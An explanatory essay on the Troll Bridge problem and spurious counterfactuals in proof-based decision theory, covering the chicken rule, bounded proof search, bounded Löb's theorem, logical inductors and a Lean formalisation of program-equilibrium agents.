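Demski finds the proof-searching agent's decision not to cross the bridge understandable but objects to its reasoning. The decision makes sense because the agent acts only on proofs, and it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, which the bridge's safety depends on. But the agent should arguably be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, and instead it has a proof that the bridge would blow up. It also seems to reason as though it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

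One commenter answered that the reasoning sounds sane when put this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent. By Gödel's theorem, I am then inconsistent, and the bridge blows up, so I had better not cross.

This corresponds to a different proof, so it is more than a paraphrase. A crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or 0. PA would then also prove that A crosses, and therefore what A gets. Crossing never yields 0, and it yields 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA would have proved either a contradiction or its own consistency, and in both cases it is inconsistent. As in Eisenstat's example, we get "A = cross → □⊥" without supposing that PA proves anything bad about crossing.

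That matters because Demski's main complaint is that the reasoning is circular. Demski compares it to the reasoning of a chess player who sees a way to win by moving the queen into danger. The player thinks that only weak players put their queen in danger, and that a weak player would bungle the rest of the attack, so the move would lose. The player then rejects the move only because considering it has made them expect to play badly afterwards.

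The commenter replied that such inferences can be reasonable. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has made several dumb moves today, should be careful with moves that work only if followed by good play. Demski conceded this, and agreed that it makes sense to expect further mistakes after a move that looks dumb for other reasons. But Demski still thought it wrong to call a move dumb *only because* one expects to play badly after it.

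A does seem to have an independent reason to think that crossing is dumb. It crosses only when it has a proof that it should, and Gödel's theorem shows that such a proof exists only if PA is inconsistent. Demski came close to accepting this, and wrote that the proof-based agent might resemble the sane case more than the crazy one. By then, Demski was putting more weight on agents that assign probabilities and could cross as a calculated risk.

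### Who controls the consistency of PA?

The complaint that A reasons as though it could control PA's consistency does not depend on circularity. One commenter asked whether someone who jumps off a roof only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise is choosing whether to be insane. The natural answer is no, because the insanity causes the jump. Another commenter argued similarly that the consistency of A's logic controls A's behaviour, not the other way round.

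The same commenter thought A's conditionals are right for an onlooker but wrong for A. An onlooker who knows A's source code and sees A step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But A, when deciding whether to cross, should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski replied that this was the very problem the post was pointing out.

Demski also compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, a standard problem in decision theory in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Since smokers are more likely to have the lesion, the theory seems to recommend not smoking, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. The agent in Troll Bridge avoids crossing for a similar reason, with the inconsistency of PA in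 the role of the lesion. Demski considers the agent's reasoning a form of evidential decision theory, because the agent adds an action to its axioms just as it would add an observation.

Some commenters defended the agent's apparent control over PA. One imagined the agent arguing that everything has such control. If someone reasoning in PA saw a ball stop and also saw it keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent. Likewise, if A's source code implies that A won't cross and A crosses anyway, PA is inconsistent. Demski did not find this absurd in itself, but he thought it absurd to be certain that the bridge will collapse, particularly when the only reason for the certainty is the certainty itself. He also objected that agents that think this way do badly.

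Staying does not protect A, which is a further difficulty for the defence. The derivation shows that A crosses only if PA is inconsistent. The converse also holds, because an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that crossing pays 10. So A crosses exactly when the troll will blow up the bridge.

| Program | Payoff if PA is consistent | Payoff if PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| always crosses | 10 | −10 |
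| always stays | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −10 |

A never does better than either of the simple programs. When PA is inconsistent, the bridge is dangerous and A crosses it, so A does no better than the program that always crosses. Its refusal to cross when PA is consistent is therefore not a form of caution and has no benefit. This failure is not entirely due to A's design, since no agent that acts on PA's proofs can be relied on if PA is inconsistent.

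A ban on inferring from an action to the proof behind it can be too broad. A commenter imagined a bridge that is safe exactly when PA proves that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. That conclusion is correct, because by Löb's theorem PA proves that the bridge is safe. Demski replied that the agent can prove this without mentioning its own action, so it could still reach the conclusion here if the inference were banned.

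In a later reply, Demski wrote that the force of Troll Bridge depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it controls what PA proves. Defenders of proof-based agents say this belief is reasonable, and therefore consider the problem unfair. The proofs support their claims that a consistent agent of this design can't cross and that there is a non-circular argument for this. They have a weaker case for using "crossing pays −10" as an answer to what would have happened. That sentence describes what must be true *if we find A on the bridge*, and nothing in U makes PA's consistency depend on where A goes.

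### Which step to give up

Demski calls this a catch-22. Without the chicken rule, spurious proofs are common. With it, each action the agent rejects remains possible in PA, but perhaps only in models where something has gone wrong with PA. The payoffs set by the troll and by Fallenstein's altered U both depend on whether that has happened. Demski thinks abandoning the rule for this reason is too severe, since nothing else is available to stop the more common spurious proofs. Another option is to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to it.

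By 2021, Demski favoured a different answer. An agent should pass Troll Bridge while still accepting everything it can prove, because an agent with looser ties to logic might escape the argument by luck. This requires blocking the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't cross". If the agent separately estimates what crossing would bring, and a proof that crossing is bad does not force that estimate down, then the agent might cross for a good reason even after finding such a proof. We could no longer infer from its crossing that PA is inconsistent, so the derivation would fail and PA would not prove that crossing is bad.

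Eisenstat had earlier presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in the broad sense of any theory whose counterfactuals can differ from its conditionals. Demski long resisted this argument because it seemed to require an account of which logical counterfactuals are correct. Eisenstat proposed that no such account is necessary. Just as probability theory constrains a person's beliefs without dictating them, a theory of counterfactuals could allow many estimates and impose only a few rules. One such rule is that if the agent takes an action, what it expected from that action must match what happens.

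Demski thinks that this rule alone allows too much, and wants the estimates to agree with the agent's conditional expectations in every situation that actually occurs. The two could differ only within a hypothetical, such as the supposition that PA proves X. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two differ. That troll would punish every agent that does not decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide by them never cross. No agent could then cross safely, so staying would no longer look like a mistake. Demski had not yet constructed a theory with these properties.

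## Agents with limited proof search and agents with probabilities

A program that runs on a real computer has to limit its search for proofs, as Slepnev's 2010 agent and Nesov's oracle-free version of the chicken rule do.

Such a limit changes what the agent's theory can prove about the agent. With an oracle, the agent's action depends on sentences of the form ¬□P, and a consistent S proves none of them. If the agent searches only proofs of up to n symbols, the corresponding sentence is "no proof of P has at most n symbols". Only finitely many proofs are that short, so if the sentence is true, it can be proved in PA by checking them all. The agent's whole run is also finite, so PA can prove which action the agent takes by going through the run step by step.

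### The chicken rule with a limit

```
A:  1. for each bill a, the ten first:
           if S proves A ≠ a in at most n symbols, return a
    2. for each bill a:
           find a payoff u such that S proves (A = a → U = u)
           in at most L symbols
    3. return the bill with the highest payoff from step 2
```

Let L be large enough for S to prove the right payoff of each bill from the source code of U, and let n be well over twice L. If S also had a proof of a wrong payoff within L symbols, the two proofs together would give a proof of A ≠ a within n symbols, and step 1 would fire. So if step 1 does not fire, the agent takes the ten.

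Suppose step 1 fires, and A returns a after finding a proof of A ≠ a. The run can be traced step by step in S, so S also proves A = a and is inconsistent. The consistency of S is therefore enough to ensure that step 1 never fires, for any number of actions checked in any order. With an oracle, the agent that searched in PA + ¬Con(PA) and checked the ten first took the five, because its theory could not prove that the first check had failed. With limited proof search, the theory can prove this, and the agent takes the ten.

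The analyst needs to assume only that S has no *short* contradictions. Suppose A's first check finds a proof of A ≠ 10. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) relies on the fact that confirming a given proof takes a further proof of at most polynomial length, that is, at most some fixed power of the original length. S can therefore prove A = 10 in polynomially many symbols, and combining this with the proof of A ≠ 10 gives a contradiction of about that length.

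The argument for the second check needs one more step. To prove A = 5, S must prove that the first check, the one for the ten, failed, and doing so by going through every string of up to n symbols would take exponentially long. But S can prove that if the first check succeeds, then S has a contradiction of polynomial length. Pudlák showed that a large class of theories can rule out their own contradictions up to a given length with proofs of polynomial length. If S is such a theory, it proves A = 5 in polynomially many symbols, which again contradicts the proof of A ≠ 5 that the second check found.

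So if PA turned out to be inconsistent but its shortest contradiction were long enough, this agent would still take the ten.

### How long PA's proof of the guarantee is

Let Con(PA, n) be the sentence "no PA proof of a contradiction has at most n symbols". In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that a theory's shortest proof of such a sentence about itself has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. He asked whether polynomial length is enough, and Pudlák showed that it is. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) states both bounds for PA itself. (In a proof system that can name any object it has proved to exist, the lower bound rises to about n/(log n)², according to Pudlák.)

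PA can therefore prove, in a number of symbols polynomial in n, that step 1 never fires and then that A = 10. A cannot find this proof. If PA proved A = 10 in slightly fewer than n symbols, it would prove A ≠ 5 within n, step 1 would fire, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, its shortest proof that the agent takes the ten is at least about as long as the longest proof the agent examines.

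*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller program with the same property. The program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound theory contains no such proof, since the program would find it and cooperate. The program therefore defects, and any proof that it defects is longer than k symbols.

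A longer search does not help the agent predict itself. The limit is part of the source code, so raising it gives a different program, whose action again has no proof within the new limit. An agent with a larger limit may still be able to predict one with a smaller limit. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a larger limit helps here in the same way as a stronger theory helps agents without limits. They also note that nobody knows whether a theory can prove its own consistency up to n in about n symbols. This matters when two agents have the same limit and one has to prove that the other's search fails.

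The sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 still matters because a stronger theory may give shorter proofs. Suppose an agent searches for proofs in PA+1 of up to n symbols. PA can prove what the agent does by tracing its run, but Pudlák conjectures that PA has no proof of length polynomial in n that PA+1 proves no contradiction within n symbols. Proving this conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so a proof is unlikely to come soon.

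Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, show that the conjecture does not extend to every true axiom that PA cannot prove. They add to PA "slow consistency", a weaker relative of Con(PA) that PA also cannot prove. PA has proofs, of length polynomial in n, that the resulting theory has no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols.

An analyst who doubts PA may need a longer proof of Con(PA, n). A very weak theory can prove it by checking every candidate proof, but the length of this proof is exponential in n. Pudlák and others conjecture that sufficiently weak theories have no polynomial-length proofs of these sentences. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* observes that, if so, a sceptic would have to accept a proof much longer than any of the contradictions it excludes.

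### Löb's theorem with a limit

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. Demski and Garrabrant's agent therefore can't be assumed safe in practice just because a search limited to k symbols can prove only finitely many sentences.

Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. The theorem is:

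If S ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some number m, S ⊢ for all k > m, p(k).

It has the following conditions.

- S can represent every computable function, can write the number k in about log k symbols, and can introduce abbreviations in its proofs.
- A function E bounds the cost of reasoning about proofs. If P has a proof of k symbols, S can prove that it does in at most E(k) symbols, and S can prove this fact about itself. These are D1 and D3 with lengths attached.
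- The limit f(k) is computable and eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c.

The proof resembles Löb's, but with a length bound on each box. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula L(k) that S proves equivalent to □_g(k) L(k) → p(k), where g(k) grows faster than log k but slowly enough for E(g(k)) to stay well below f(k). S then derives L(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Proving L(k) for a particular k only requires substituting that number, which adds about log k symbols. The resulting proof has at most g(k) symbols when k is large, so □_g(k) L(k) holds and p(k) follows.

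S's proof uses some of the inequalities between these lengths, so the claim that f eventually outgrows the other functions must be provable in S, not just true. Showing this for a specific proof system and coding is part of an open problem that Levine lists.

Let Aₖ be Demski and Garrabrant's agent with a limit of k symbols, and let P(k) be the spurious sentence that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0. If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, Aₖ finds a suitable proof and takes the five, which makes P(k) true. S proves this for all k, so by Critch's theorem S also proves P(k) for all large k. The proof for a particular k has about log k symbols, well within the agent's limit. So Aₖ, an ordinary program that halts, takes the five whenever k is large enough. If k is too small for the agent to find any suitable proof, it takes the ten by default.

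It is unclear how large k must be. Critch argues that E should be roughly proportional to k for practical theorem provers, but does not prove it. For a version of PA, Duclaux and colleagues prove a degree-16 polynomial bound and show that the argument still works. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ falls below k only when k exceeds about 10³². This is a limitation of the bound, and the true threshold could be far lower. Levine's open problem is to find an explicit threshold, which would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

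### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An agent that has too little time to prove what its actions lead to could estimate the payoffs instead. The standard method is to condition on the action. The probability that U = 10 given A = 10 is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability that A = 10. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, this ratio is 0/0.

Benson-Tilsen describes this as the form that spurious counterfactuals take for agents with probabilities. If PA rules out an action, it proves every payoff for that action. Probability theory instead leaves the payoff of an action with probability zero undefined, so any number the agent fills in is arbitrary.

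For an agent that uses probabilities, the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework, developed by Christiano, this may give such actions only an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. The agent could then condition on the action, but its estimate would rest entirely on possibilities it gives almost no weight. Modal UDT had a similar problem in Fallenstein's altered five-and-ten problem, where it evaluated taking the ten using only nonstandard models.

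### Logical inductors

Most work on conditioning in this setting uses logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine explains them as a market in which each sentence is a stock and its price on day n is its probability, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. The market is a logical inductor if no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

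Garrabrant (2017) gives a five-and-ten problem for an agent of this kind in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. On day n, the agent takes the five if its expected payoff given that it takes the five is higher than its expected payoff given that it takes the ten. Otherwise it takes the ten. The payoff is one tenth of the bill's value, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1.

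With some logical inductors, such an agent ends up always taking the five instead of learning to take the ten. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It uses conditional contracts, which are void if their condition turns out false, to push the expected payoff of the five to about 0.5 and that of the ten to about 0. The agent then takes the five. The trader loses nothing, because its contracts on the five were accurate and its contracts on the ten are void, so it can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to correct the price.

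This meets the definition of a logical inductor because the false estimate is never tested. Likewise, P was true because the "if" part of its claim about the ten was false.

Slepnev commented that an agent with an oracle doesn't need the chicken rule, as the best-payoff-first loop shows, so this obstacle seems to come from the approximation rather than from what it approximates. Eisenstat agreed that proofs can solve the example, provided the market respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has already been proved. Then, once "A = 10 → U = 1" has a proof, the estimate for the ten is correct as long as taking the ten has positive probability. But Eisenstat regarded the example as an illustration. In the harder cases, the agent cannot prove such conditionals in the time it has and must generalise from experience.

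### Random exploration

Garrabrant considers a repair he calls analogous to the chicken rule. The agent immediately takes any action to which the market gives a probability below some small ε. The market cannot predict exactly when this will happen, so the effect is like occasional random exploration. When the agent takes the ten, the rich trader's contracts on the ten are settled and the trader loses money. In the long run the agent takes the ten on all but about a fraction ε of days.

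The agent keeps taking actions it considers bad, and one of them could be disastrous. The original chicken rule avoids this when the theory is sound, because the rule never fires.

A commenter suggested a simpler repair, which was to give traders who bet on every action enough money to keep each action's probability from falling below ε. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader would still lose nothing, because its contracts are void unless the agent takes the ten. A market probability of at least ε therefore isn't enough if the agent never takes the action.

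Garrabrant's main criticism is that an action the agent takes at random, as exploration, may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to predict and imitate it. The opponent cannot foresee the agent's random defections, so they benefit the agent. The agent learns from them that defecting is better and starts to defect deliberately. The opponent can foresee the deliberate defections, so it defects too.

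In a numerical version of this problem, the payoff is

U = (A + 100 × p) / 1000,

where p is the probability that the agent's own market gives to its taking the five. An agent that almost always takes the five gets about 0.105, and one that almost always takes the ten gets about 0.01. But on any given day, p is already fixed and does not depend on whether the agent explores. Whenever the agent compares the bills, the ten looks better by 0.005. So it learns to take the ten and loses the much larger reward for being predictable.

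Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee the exploration. Each day, the agent sees a random bit that the predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward to the extent that the predictor expects it to take the five when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1. With the same numbers as before, this yields 0.0575 on average. But an agent that sees a 0 gains nothing that day by taking the five, and one that sees a 1 cannot change what it would have done after a 0. So the agent takes the ten in both cases and gets about 0.01.

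An updateless agent would choose its whole policy using the beliefs it had before it saw the bit. Garrabrant's difficulty is that a logical inductor has no fixed starting beliefs to return to. This difficulty has nothing to do with spurious counterfactuals, so a perfect replacement for the chicken rule would not remove it.

### Is an agent ever certain of its own action?

A natural objection to the problem is that real agents never assign a probability of exactly 0 to any action they might take. Hardware can fail, so an agent should always leave some chance that it will take the other bill. Demski and Garrabrant reply in *Embedded Agency* that the spurious proof still works in the likely case.

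Suppose, for example, that the hardware runs the agent's program correctly with probability 0.99, and otherwise a fault picks one of the bills at random. The agent looks for proofs about what its program's output leads to when the hardware works. The Löbian argument applies to that case unchanged, so the agent proves that returning 5 pays 5 and returning 10 pays 0. The fault adds 0.01 × 7.5 = 0.075 to both options, so the agent compares 5.025 with 0.075 and returns 5. Its uncertainty about which bill it will get does not make it uncertain about what its program returns.

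The objection is stronger if the agent conditions on the bill it ends up with. Even if its program is certain to return 5, a fault sometimes gives it the ten, which is worth 10. Its estimate for the ten is therefore right, and it has reason to switch.

This works only because faults are harmless here. Suppose each fault also costs 20 to repair. An agent whose program returns 5 gets the ten only when there is a fault, so it expects the ten to bring 10 − 20 = −10. It expects about 4.90 from the five, so it keeps returning 5. Both estimates correctly describe what happens when this agent ends up with each bill, but they are the wrong guide to what returning 10 would bring. As in Troll Bridge, the rejected action is possible only when something else has gone wrong.

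### Proofs checked by a machine

Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised proof-based game theory in Lean 4, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. An earlier Lean library, by A. M. Berns, covers agents with unlimited proof search. The new work covers programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length and play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code.

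The programs search for proofs in S, which is PA with two extra symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. Lean serves as the analyst and proves that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself. The searches would take far too long to run, so Lean proves what their results would be.

In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent if its proof-search limit is large enough.

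The reason is the same as in the five-and-ten problem. A short enough proof of the conditional would make the program defect, which would make the conditional true. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then yields such a proof. Experts on Löb's theorem had published an example containing a spurious counterfactual without noticing it.

Another result answers a question that the 2022 paper left open. One program cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and a second defects only if it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping the two actions turns the first program into the second, and turns every proof in S into a proof of the same length. So when the programs meet, they take opposite actions. The first cannot cooperate with a defector, because S is sound, so it defects and the second cooperates, whatever their common limit on proof length.

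The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. About 96,000 of those lines prove a single fact, the version of D3 with lengths attached. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so it does not matter who or what wrote it. A reader still has to trust the kernel, Lean's three standard axioms and an existing library of logic, and check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

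Lean proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. In the other nine, one program has to find a proof that another program's search fails. For these, the Lean proofs establish the outcome both if such a proof fits within the limit and if it does not. Showing that it fits would also settle the open question of how short S's proof of its own consistency up to n can be.
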